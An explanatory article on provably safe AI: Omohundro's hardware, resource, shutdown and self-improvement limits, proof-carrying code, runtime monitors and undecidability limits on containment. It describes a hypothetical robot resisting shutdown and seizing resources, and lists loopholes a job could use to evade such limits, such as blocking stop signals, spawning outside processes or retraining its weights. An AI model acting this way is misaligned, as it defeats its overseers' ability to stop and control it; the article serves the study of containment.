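# Provably safe AI: programs proved to stay on chosen hardware, within set resources and under a working off switch

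## What is a provably safe program, and where did the idea come from?

A provably safe program is a computer program for which there is a mathematical proof that it will never break a stated rule, whatever input it receives, provided that the machine under it behaves as described. The techniques for writing such proofs go by the name of formal methods, and engineers have long used them on chip designs and on software whose failure would be dangerous. In 2013 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed using them to contain autonomous systems, meaning systems that choose their actions without a person approving each one. He set out the proposal in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), which appeared in a journal the following year, and in posts drawn from it, chiefly *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) and *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive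 way forward* (2013). Early autonomous systems, he wrote, should provably obey constraints such as these:

- the system runs only on specified hardware;
- it uses only specified resources;
- it shuts down reliably in specified conditions;
- it limits its self-improvement so that these constraints survive it.

Omohundro meant them for early systems in a severely restricted setting, and left proofs about systems acting freely in the world for later. In the slides of two 2011 talks, *Design Principles for Safe AGI* and *Minds Making Minds*, he also asked for proof that any computation the program starts will keep to the same limits, a requirement missing from the 2013 list. The four items on that list may still cover it, depending on how they are written.

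### The reasoning behind the limits

Omohundro expected designers to build autonomous systems around a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. An ideal system of this kind follows the plan *a* that maximizes

Σ U(s₁, …, s_N) · P(s₁, …, s_N | a)

where the sum runs over every sequence of sensory inputs that the system might receive, U is the score of a sequence and P is its probability under the plan. Whatever U leaves out counts for nothing.

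Omohundro's example is a chess robot whose utility function U rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it can play no more chess, so plans that prevent the unplugging score higher. If the roboticist keeps trying, plans that permanently stop the roboticist score higher still. More computing power would improve the robot's play, as would money for chess books and tutors, and copies on other machines would protect against the loss of one. Omohundro held that the same reasoning applies to most goals, since most require physical and computational resources. He called the resulting tendencies towards self-protection, acquiring resources, efficiency and self-improvement "drives".

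In his 2011 slides, Omohundro listed as theorems that rational systems resist shutdown and that they seek more resources. The theorems assume, among other things, that the mind is outside the environment it acts on, which isn't true of a program on a computer that people can unplug. Exact maximization is also out of reach because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of steps N. Omohundro answered that sufficiently powerful approximations show the same drives. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the argument intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to formalize it.

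The case for the limits does not depend on that work, because a designer can impose them on a system with any utility function. They restrict how the system can pursue its goal without changing the goal. A chess robot confined to listed machines cannot copy itself elsewhere, and under a fixed resource budget it gains nothing from breaking into a data centre. A reliable shutdown defeats any plan it has to stay switched on. The limit on self-improvement is meant to stop the robot from removing the other constraints from its own code. Omohundro (2008) had earlier thought that trying to stop or limit self-improvement would probably not be viable, and warned that there are endless ways around internal restrictions unless someone formulates them with extreme care.

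Omohundro saw a danger in constraining a system that has reason to break its constraints, because it would look for situations in which the mathematical description of its hardware is wrong and exploit them. So he wanted designers to choose a utility function that favours compliance, as well as prove compliance from outside. He did not think the utility function was enough by itself, since a system that aims to obey may fail to find actions that comply, or may interpret the rule differently from its designers.

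As a general fallback, he proposed that a system shut itself down whenever any parameter of its environment leaves tightly specified bounds. A theorem about a program covers only the conditions stated in it, so when those conditions no longer hold, the theorem gives no assurance and the program should stop. This rule helps only with parameters that somebody thought to measure.

The limits were also meant to be temporary. Masons support a stone arch with a wooden form while they build it, then remove the form when the arch can stand. Similarly, people would use each provably safe system to help build a more powerful and less limited successor. In the 2011 slides, the first systems, S₁, run on ordinary hardware within proved limits. People use them to design hardware that is easier to describe mathematically, to model human values, to draft a social contract for AI systems and to plan defences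 against harmful ones. They also use S₁ to design S₂, which has fewer constraints but stronger formal guarantees, and S₂ to design S₃. Omohundro called the starting point a conundrum because the safety work itself needs capable AI. S₁ must be limited enough for people to prove it safe and capable enough to do research that people have not managed alone.

### Specification, machine model, proof and checker

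A proof that a program keeps to a limit requires a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do. For example, "does not use too much memory" is too vague, but it could be tightened to "never occupies more than 64 mebibytes of memory", which is close to a specification. The proof also requires a machine model, a mathematical description of the hardware and operating system that includes how each instruction changes the machine's registers and memory.

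The proof is a sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule of inference. The last formula states that every run of the program on the modeled machine meets the specification. Because the proof treats the inputs as variables, it covers all these runs, while testing covers only the ones somebody tried.

A proof checker is a small program that tests each step of a proof in order. Checking requires no insight into the program the proof is about or into why the proof works. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Omohundro and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark cite the checker for Metamath, a system for writing mathematics in machine-readable form. The checker is 300 lines of Python code, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof.

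Finding a proof is harder than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. If each symbol could take two values, a blind search for a proof of 40 symbols would face 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion. Someone who knows the right halfway point can instead search for two proofs of 20 symbols, among 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ candidates, about two million. Much of the skill of a mathematician or a theorem-proving program lies in guessing such halfway points. A wrong guess only wastes time, because the checker rejects any proof whose steps don't connect.

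Because of this asymmetry, a person can accept a proof from a source they do not trust. They still have to trust the hardware, software and assumptions that must be right for the guarantee to hold. These make up the trusted base, which is easy to underestimate. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system UNIX, described in his Turing Award lecture how to doctor a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The doctored compiler would insert a back door into UNIX, and would insert the same trick into any new compiler built from clean source code. A proof about the source code of UNIX and the new compiler could be valid while the back door stayed in place. Omohundro concluded that trust needs formal support at every level of a system, starting with proof checkers, since they are short enough for people to verify directly. The specification also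 belongs to the trusted base, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof that a program obeys the wrong rule.

### Proof-carrying code

About seventeen years before Omohundro's proposal, Necula and Lee at Carnegie Mellon University built a working system of this kind for small programs. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) showed how an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer, can accept machine code from an unknown source and run it in the kernel's own memory. In their method, which they called proof-carrying code, the code comes with a proof that it meets the host's specification.

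The host first publishes a safety policy. In their worked example the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user process, and each entry has two parts, a tag and a data word. A user may install code that works on his own entry. That code may read both parts, may write the data word only if the tag is not zero, and may touch no other entry. Write r0 for the address of the tag, with the data word 8 bytes further on. The kernel then guarantees to the code that

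readable(r0), readable(r0 + 8), and if tag ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8).

The machine model describes the DEC Alpha, a processor of the time, but adds a check on each memory access. A read goes ahead only if the address is readable, and a write only if it is writable. Otherwise execution gets stuck. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. The real chip makes no such checks, but the proof shows that they would always succeed, so the program behaves the same without them.

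The producer of the code now turns the program into a formula. A mechanical procedure works backwards from the last instruction, adds a condition for every read and write, and splits into two cases at every branch. Necula and Lee's sample program has seven instructions and adds one to the data word when the tag permits it. Its formula requires that, for every r0 and every state of memory consistent with the kernel's guarantee,

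readable(r0 + 8), readable(r0 + 8 − 8), and if tag ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8).

The middle condition looks odd because the program finds the tag's address by adding 8 to r0 and then subtracting 8. Proving the condition requires the fact that r0 + 8 − 8 = r0. Because the machine's arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴, this holds only if r0 starts as a valid 64-bit value, so the kernel's full guarantee includes that too. A theorem prover finds the proof, and the producer sends it with the code.

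The host computes the formula itself from the code it received, then runs the checker to see whether the enclosed proof establishes that formula, so it doesn't have to trust the producer's work. If the proof passes, the host can run the code any number of times with no further checks. An attacker who alters the code will probably change the formula, and the proof will then fail the check. If the attacker alters the code and proof together so that they still match, the altered program is still safe.

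Necula and Lee tried the method on four packet filters, short routines of 8 to 47 instructions that decide which network traffic an application receives. Their theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. Checking a proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, with a checker of about five pages of C code. Because the filters needed no checks while running, they were about ten times as fast as the standard interpreted kind. The safety policy concerned memory, but Necula and Lee noted that a designer with some ingenuity could write policies on resource use in the same way. Such a policy would be a small-scale version of the second of Omohundro's constraints.

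These were tiny programs without loops. For a program with a loop, someone must supply an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Necula wrote in *Proof-Carrying Code* that finding invariants is the main difficulty in certification. He thought proving finished programs safe was unlikely to scale to realistic sizes, and was more hopeful about compilers that produce the proof while they translate the code.

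### The 2023 proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro made proof-carrying code the centre of a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Creating proofs had been the bottleneck, and they expected machine learning to remove it by finding proofs too complex for people to create. In their plan, AI systems discover the algorithms, write the code and search for the proof, which nobody has to understand. People control the specification, with AI assistance, and write the checker, which no AI may write or change.

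Tegmark and Omohundro considered the inner workings of neural networks too messy for formal verification, so the finished programs would mostly be ordinary code. A network would first learn a task, and AI would then turn what it had learned into code that a prover can handle. One way to do this is to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that the tools for this were not yet powerful enough.

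Tegmark and Omohundro's main addition to the 2013 scheme is "provably compliant hardware", meaning chips and devices that can run only code carrying an accepted proof. In Necula's scheme, the host was a kernel, and checking proofs was optional. Tegmark and Omohundro want a worldwide industry standard for the hardware, with stricter specifications where the risk is greater. They would extend the same principle to drones, laboratory machines and chip factories, each under a "provable contract", in which secure hardware checks an action against a formal rule before the action happens. Several of the uses they list are versions of Omohundro's constraints, including programs that expire, processors that work only in permitted places, and processors that stop when a regulator cuts off their supply of cryptographic tokens.

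Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible, and that any safety property without a proof leaves a way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find. They value evaluations and training on human preferences, but think neither is sufficient against such an adversary. They call building AI that provably satisfies human specifications "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI", and say that anyone who favours another approach should explain in detail how it guarantees success.

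## How are the four limits written as formal statements?

Omohundro stated the four limits in one English sentence. A proof requires each limit to be written as a formula about what a program does while it runs, and whoever writes the formula must decide what counts as a machine, a resource, a halt and a change of code.

For example, an operator might want to run a small job only on machines A and B. The job may use at most 64 MiB of memory and execute at most 10⁹ instructions in total. It must halt within 100 milliseconds of a stop signal, and it may accept new code only with a checked proof that the code meets the same limits.

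### Traces

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, describe a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states,

σ = s₀ s₁ s₂ …

in which each state after s₀ results from a single indivisible action in the state before it. Such a sequence is a trace. If the program finishes, its final state repeats forever. A property is a set of traces, and a program has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set.

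For the example job, each state s has to record:

- host(s), the machine that is running the job;
- mem(s), the memory that the job occupies;
- n(s), the number of instructions that the job has executed since it started;
- t(s), the time on a clock outside the job;
- stop(s), which is true once a stop signal has arrived;
- halted(s), which is true if the job has halted;
- code(s), the job's program.

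The clock has to be outside the job, because a clock that stopped with the program would never reach a deadline. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues rule out a stopped clock by allowing only infinite traces in which the clock ticks infinitely often, and the finite beginnings of those traces.

### The four formulas

Let H be the set of allowed machines, here {A, B}. The hardware limit is

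for every i: host(sᵢ) ∈ H.

In words, every step of the job takes place on an allowed machine.

The resource limit, with M = 64 MiB and C = 10⁹, is

for every i: mem(sᵢ) ≤ M and n(sᵢ) ≤ C.

Memory use can rise and fall, so the job may free memory and use it again. The instruction count only rises.

The shutdown limit, with k = 100 ms, is

for every i and every j ≥ i: if stop(sᵢ) and t(sⱼ) ≥ t(sᵢ) + k, then halted(sⱼ).

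Because the formula covers every state after the deadline, it requires the job to stay halted as well as to halt.

The self-improvement limit is

for every i: if code(sᵢ₊₁) ≠ code(sᵢ), then the job has presented a proof π for which check(π, sᵢ₊₁, L) = valid.

Here "check" is the proof checker and L is the text of all four limits, including this one. If L contained only the other three, the first successor would obey them but could install a second successor without checking it, and the second might not obey any of the limits.

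The checker receives the whole state sᵢ₊₁ because the proof must cover the new code from the point where it takes over. If the count n went back to zero at every code change, a job could replace itself after 999 million instructions, receive another billion, and repeat this forever. So the new code has to inherit the instruction count, the memory in use and any stop signal that has arrived.

These formulas still have to be connected to a machine model. Appel and Felten (2001) show one way in *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code*. They describe the machine by a step relation, which lists the states that one instruction can lead to from each state of the registers and memory. The policy writer forbids an action by removing the corresponding steps from the relation. As in Necula and Lee's scheme, a program is safe if it never gets stuck.

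To limit quantities, Appel and Felten add imaginary registers that no real instruction can read or write. One of their policies lets a program execute at most K instructions between calls to the host. An imaginary register starts at K, drops by one with each instruction, and resets with each call. At zero, no further instruction is legal. For the example job, the register would start at 10⁹ and never reset. The model would also need a halted state that can repeat without lowering the count. Otherwise, a job that stopped on time would count as stuck. The real chip doesn't need this register, just as it didn't need Necula and Lee's memory checks.

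### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider divide requirements into two basic kinds. A safety property stipulates that some bad thing never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P:

if σ ∉ P, then for some i and every continuation β, s₀ … sᵢ β ∉ P.

A liveness property stipulates that some good thing eventually happens. Every finite beginning α can still turn out well:

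for every α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

"Halts within 100 ms of a stop signal" is a safety property. If the job is still running 101 ms after the signal, the record up to that moment proves a violation, and nothing the job does later can undo it. "Eventually halts after a stop signal" is a liveness property. A job still running an hour after the signal may halt in the next second, so an operator can never prove a violation from a finite record.

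All four limits in the example, with their numerical bounds, are safety properties. The instruction limit also provides part of what a liveness property would guarantee, because a job that never executes more than 10⁹ instructions must eventually stop executing them.

Safety and liveness properties are also proved differently. For a safety property, the prover looks for an invariant that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A proof of liveness typically uses a quantity that falls as the program proceeds and cannot fall forever. Many requirements combine the two kinds, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "after a stop signal the job starts no new work and eventually halts" combines a safety property (starting no new work) with a liveness property (eventually halting).

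### What a monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor, a mechanism that watches a running program and stops it before it breaks a rule, can impose some limits without any proof about the program. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is observe the program's steps and terminate the program. He found that they are all safety properties, for the following reasons:

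- The monitor sees only one trace, so the rule must judge each trace by itself. Secrecy fails this test, because whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been in other runs.
- The monitor cannot see the future. It must reject a forbidden beginning even if later steps might make up for it, since the program may stop before taking them.
- If the monitor rejects a trace, it must do so after finitely many steps.

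Schneider represents the monitor as an automaton, a device whose state changes with each step of the program. If the automaton has no transition for the next step, the monitor terminates the program. Two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", are enough to forbid a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The example job's monitor would need to store the instruction count, the memory in use and the time of any stop signal. Monitors are also easy to combine, so four monitors that each enforce one limit can together enforce all four.

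The converse is false, because such a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. The monitor can terminate the program but cannot stop time, so the wait continues past the limit. If the limit is measured in execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting execution.

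This seems to put the 100 ms deadline out of reach, but Basin and colleagues draw a helpful distinction between actions that a monitor can prevent and actions that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking the login, but it cannot enforce "a delivery follows every request within three time units", because it cannot prevent the tick that would violate the rule.

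By this test, whether the shutdown limit is enforceable depends on what "halted" means. If it means that the job executes no more instructions, the job violates the limit by executing one after the deadline, which a monitor can prevent. If it means that the job has saved its files and closed its connections, the job violates the limit when the deadline passes before that work is finished. A monitor can't prevent this, because it can't stop the clock and terminating the job would not finish the work.

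The wording of the self-improvement limit matters for a similar reason. A monitor cannot observe whether the new code meets the limits, because that is a claim about every future run of the code. The formula therefore requires the job to present a proof before the change, and the monitor can run the checker on that proof. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) similarly recommends that anyone who wants evidence of compliance require something the program visibly does, such as performing a given action before its first write.

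All of this assumes that the monitor observes every relevant step, can terminate the job, and keeps its own state where the job cannot alter it.

### Monitors that alter actions

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors they call edit automata, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. These monitors can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect, then release them once the series has become acceptable, much as databases handle transactions.

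Edit automata can enforce some properties that are not safety properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The automaton withholds the program's actions until the audit occurs, so a run without an audit has no visible effect.

The technique does not work for "eventually halts". Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to leave acceptable runs unchanged. At every moment the program might be about to halt, which would make its run so far acceptable, so the monitor must let everything through. If the program then runs forever, the monitor will have let through the whole forbidden run. A fixed deadline avoids this problem because a run becomes unacceptable as soon as it passes the deadline.

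Holding actions back also has practical limits. A monitor cannot hold back an email until the reply arrives, and it cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) applies edit automata to AI agents that call external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between AI models and other software. Its monitor can suppress calls above a set rate, ask for the user's consent before a risky operation, and remove suspicious text from a call. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) analyses a weaker device, a deterministic gate that decides on each tool call before it happens and cannot take back a call it has allowed. If a policy permits at least one run, the gate can enforce it exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognize which beginnings of runs are acceptable. Letting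 the gate substitute a different call does not allow it to enforce any more policies.

For the four limits, letting a monitor alter a program's actions is mainly a convenience. For example, it can refuse a request for more memory without killing the job.

### How the formulas can mislead

A program that halts immediately on machine A satisfies all four limits. Schneider points out that ruling out more runs never violates a safety property, and in the extreme case a policy permits no runs. Pérez-Acle gives the related example of a program that runs forever without any visible action, which satisfies every prohibition on visible actions but not a requirement to answer. An operator who wants useful work must add a separate requirement, such as an answer within 10⁹ instructions unless a stop signal arrives first.

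The formulas also leave every unlisted resource unlimited. The example job can fill a disk, flood a network or occupy a graphics processor for a week without violating its specification, which covers only memory and instructions. Even a listed item can have gaps. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way the program could send one, and some of those ways are hard to find. "Occupies memory" is similarly hard to define if the operating system holds data on the job's behalf.

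Several ordinary words in the limits need definitions of their own.

**Machine.** If A names a virtual machine (a simulated computer that an operator can move between physical computers), the job can move to a different building while host(s) still equals A. If A is a physical computer, someone has to decide whether it includes the separate processors on its network card.

**Halted.** A job may stop executing instructions while a saved copy of its memory remains on disk. The formula forbids the job from resuming, but it doesn't forbid someone from starting the copy as a new job with a new trace and a full budget.

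**Stop signal.** In the formula, stop(s) becomes true when the signal arrives, so a job that blocks its incoming messages never has to halt. Making stop(s) true when the operator sends the signal removes this loophole, but the machine model must then set a maximum delivery time. Without one, no job that waits for the signal can meet the deadline.

**Self.** A neural network's behaviour depends largely on its weights, which are numbers that the surrounding program reads as data. If code(s) covers only the program, the job can retrain the network without presenting a proof. If code(s) covers all data that affects behaviour, the job needs a new proof whenever it changes a variable, so someone has to decide which data code(s) should cover.

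Rules that look reasonable individually can also cause mistakes when combined. Appel and Felten based an example on an existing compiler's policy, which treated "this address is readable" as a permanent fact about an address. They imagined a later designer adding two rules: a program may not exit until at least 30 words of memory are readable, and the host guarantees that the program can obtain at least 100. The designer intends every program to request memory before it exits. But if readability never changes, the words that will be readable after a request are readable already, so a program that exits at once has a valid proof that it follows the rules. Making readability depend on the current state removes the error.

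A policy can also fail in two extreme ways. If its axioms contradict each other, every statement follows from them and the checker will accept any program. If no step can satisfy one of its rules, the checker will reject every program that needs a step the rule governs. Appel and Felten guard against contradictions by defining the policy's terms within a logic known to be consistent and proving each axiom there as a theorem. To catch rules that nothing can satisfy, they suggest writing a simple working version of each host function and proving that it meets its specification.

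### Including every computation that the job causes

The four formulas above do not cover other computations the job starts, because host, mem, n, halted and code describe only the job itself. The job could stay on machine A and start a process that uses a terabyte of memory on machine C, and every state in the job's trace would still satisfy all four limits.

A wider statement replaces the job with a group. Let Dᵢ be the smallest set that contains the job and every computation that a member of the set has started by step i. It includes children, their children and so on, and it keeps members that have finished. Each quantity now also depends on the member p:

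- **Hardware:** for every i and every p in Dᵢ that has not halted, host(p, sᵢ) ∈ H.
- **Resources:** for every i, Σ mem(p, sᵢ) ≤ M and Σ n(p, sᵢ) ≤ C, where both sums run over all p in Dᵢ.
- **Shutdown:** for every i and every j ≥ i, if stop(sᵢ) and t(sⱼ) ≥ t(sᵢ) + k, then halted(p, sⱼ) for every p in Dⱼ.
- **Self-improvement:** whenever a member changes its code or starts a new member, it has first presented a checked proof that the whole group will still meet the limits.

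The formulas use sums because a separate limit on each process would be much weaker. A hundred child processes using 64 MiB each would occupy 6,400 MiB, although each would meet the original memory limit. Finished members stay in the set so that the instructions they used still count. The shutdown formula uses Dⱼ, the group at the later time, because a member could start another process between the signal and the deadline.

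The word "started" is now the hard one to define. An operating system can record when one process creates another. It is less clear whether a job has started something when it writes a file that a scheduler runs at midnight, sends a request that makes a company's server compute something, or emails a program to a person who then runs it. A narrow definition excludes these cases, while a broad one requires a machine model that includes the scheduler, the server and perhaps the person.

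The trace must also cover more machines, since a trace of only A and B doesn't record what happens on C. One alternative is a stricter rule that forbids every member of the group from sending anything beyond A and B or leaving behind anything that will run later. A monitor on those two machines could check this rule without a model of the outside world, provided it observes every route out. As Schneider observes, a mechanism that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the weaker one, but it may forbid harmless runs. Here it would prevent the job from using any outside service or sending its result to a user on another machine.

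## If program behaviour is undecidable, what can still be proved?

Each of the four limits is a claim about everything a program will ever do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some claims of this kind have no general test. His example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input or runs forever.

Suppose a program D could always determine correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program halts when it receives its own text as input. G then loops forever if D's answer is "halts", and halts if D's answer is "runs forever". When G receives its own text, D's answer is wrong either way, so no such D can exist.

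A question is undecidable if no single procedure answers every case of it correctly in finite time. Individual cases can still be easy. In the halting problem, for example, a program that only prints one line clearly halts. Running a program that halts will eventually show that it does, but no amount of waiting can show that a program will run forever.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided that it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No procedure can decide such a property for every program. Similar proofs show that no general procedure can decide whether a system that rewrites itself will stay safe, or whether a program can ever obtain a given access right.

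The undecidability of program behaviour does not extend to properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Some properties of a run are decidable too. An operator can find out whether a program executes more than 10⁹ instructions on a given input by running it and counting them.

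### The containment argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to an AI far more capable than any person. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether a program R, given the state of the world D as input, will harm people. A controller would run R if the answer is no and block it if the answer is yes. To show that Harm cannot exist, they take any computation T and build a program with two steps:

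1. run T;
2. harm people.

The program reaches step 2 only if T halts. A correct Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment is "incomputable", and that in practice any method of deciding whether a machine is harmful will sometimes be wrong.

Their definition of containment requires the controller to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one, so a controller that also blocks some harmless runs does not count. They also assume that the AI can simulate any program and that its language includes an operation that harms people.

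That last assumption matters for Omohundro's constraints. Suppose an interpreter can run any program but gives it no instruction for reaching a network. Nobody can predict in general whether a program on this interpreter will halt, but one can prove that it never contacts another machine by checking each of the interpreter's instructions. But even text on a screen can cause harm, so no designer can prevent harm by removing a single instruction. The theorem is therefore a bigger obstacle to proving that a program harms nobody than to proving that it runs only on machines A and B.

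*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

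Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restrictions of this kind. They argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, likewise considers the worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself, and concludes that people cannot fully control it, although he accepts that they can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

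The disagreement is about whether a very capable system can belong to a class of programs that people know how to verify. Such classes can be infinite. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, start from a finite set of operations proved to have a desired property. Any program that combines these operations in ways that preserve the property also has it. Their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, gives the example of an ordinary feed-forward neural network, which always halts because each layer performs a fixed amount of computation. If a programmer puts the network in a loop, as in an AI agent, halting is no longer guaranteed unless the loop has a step counter.

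### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that can read a program's code and has no time limit for deciding whether to admit it. The gatekeeper has a rulebook, a procedure that accepts a program only with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He calls a class of programs confirmable if some rulebook has a certificate for every program in the class and for none outside it. Finding the certificate may take any amount of time.

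His main theorem covers three rules:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: never perform a certain action | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same output whichever value a secret bit has | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every input | No | No |

If a program violates a prohibition, a record of its run up to the forbidden action proves the violation. Compliance is harder to prove. The two-step program above is safe exactly when T runs forever. If every safe program of this form had a certificate, anyone could solve the halting problem by running T while searching for a certificate, because either T would halt or the search would find one.

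For confidentiality, suppose a program publishes the secret bit only after T halts. It keeps the secret exactly when T runs forever, so nobody can confirm every case of compliance. A second program publishes 0 at once if the secret bit is 0, but runs T before publishing 0 if the bit is 1. If T never halts, the program publishes 0 when the bit is 0 and nothing when it is 1, so the output depends on the secret. Confirming this leak also requires evidence that T runs forever.

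The response rule fails in a similar way. A program that runs T before answering breaks the rule exactly when T runs forever. Another program receives a number n, runs T for n steps, and then answers only if T has not halted. This program obeys the rule exactly when T runs forever.

The four limits with numerical bounds work like prohibitions, so a monitor that sees every relevant step can catch any violation. But without a bound on running time, no set of proof rules can prove that every compliant program complies. A shutdown rule that had no deadline and covered every moment when the signal might arrive would be as hard to confirm as the response rule.

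Even a short, readable program can be hard to prove safe or unsafe. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action if it finds an exception. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, and nobody knows whether it is. There is no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes any practical test. In his trial, it passed every test of up to a million steps. For comparison, a program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million performed the forbidden action at step 1,001.

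### The safe program that a rulebook omits

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program, q, that a given rulebook will never certify, as long as the rulebook is sound, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe program. The program searches all possible certificates for one that the rulebook would accept as evidence that q is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A standard theorem of computability allows a program to refer to its own code.

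If such a certificate existed, q would perform the action, and the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook never does this, so the search never succeeds. Therefore q is safe but has no certificate.

The omitted program q consists of the rulebook's verifier and a fixed wrapper, so if the verifier is n bits long, q is n bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers between 64 and 409 characters long, and the wrapper added 938 to 949 characters. None of the checkers certified its own q, and none of the four programs performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

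Adding q to the rulebook does not complete it, because the same construction then yields another program that the enlarged rulebook omits. A person who trusts the rulebook can see that q is safe by following the argument above, but the rulebook contains no certificate for q. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reaches a related result for AI systems that never make a false claim and that people assume never do. Any such system is unable to solve some program-verification tasks that a person can solve easily and provably. The paper acknowledges that its definitions of safety and trust are strict and that real deployments may use more practical ones.

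### How often random programs cause trouble

These constructions are deliberately awkward. To see how ordinary programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple three-register machine, with 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. He ran each program for a fixed number of steps, from 4 to 4,096, and counted it as safe if it had not performed the forbidden action by then.

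Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and the median first violation came between steps 2 and 6 at every program length. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across all lengths, the 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

Running the confidentiality test for longer did not remove every error. From 64 steps upwards, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length. At 4,096 steps it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. Each of these published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds. Wherever the test stopped, one output was longer than the other, so the two looked different.

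Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. However, he tested random strings of instructions and excluded from the error counts any programs that his methods could not classify. Those could include programs that commit violations very late. An operator can also learn little from the results about code from a capable system that is trying to get past the check, which is the case Omohundro worried about.

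### What a time limit changes

If a rule covers only the first T steps of a run, a checker can decide it by running the program for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that for every checker that is always right, some program forces it to take about T steps, up to a constant factor. This program runs the checker on the program's own code, then performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". If the verdict arrived in time for the program to act within T steps, it would be wrong.

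Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs built to defeat them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran it for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

For the job described earlier, T is 10⁹ instructions. A processor that executes a billion instructions a second can run the job to its limit in one second, so a single run is quick to check. Checking every possible input is much slower because, as Melo and colleagues note, an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. At one second each, checking every value of a 64-bit input would take nearly 600 billion years, whereas a proof covers all the inputs at once.

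Without the instruction limit, even a single run could be infeasible to check. The job's 64 MiB of memory is about 5.4 × 10⁸ bits, so it has 2^(5.4 × 10⁸) possible states, a number with about 160 million digits. If the job receives no further input, it must repeat a state within about that many steps, and from then on it only repeats itself. Its behaviour is therefore decidable in principle. But Pérez-Acle shows that, for programs with m bits of state, an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^m steps in the worst case. The checker also needs roughly m bits of state, so it cannot be much smaller than the programs it checks. The instruction limit therefore helps in checking the other three limits too, because it reduces the worst case for one run from about 2^(5.4 × 10⁸) steps to a billion.

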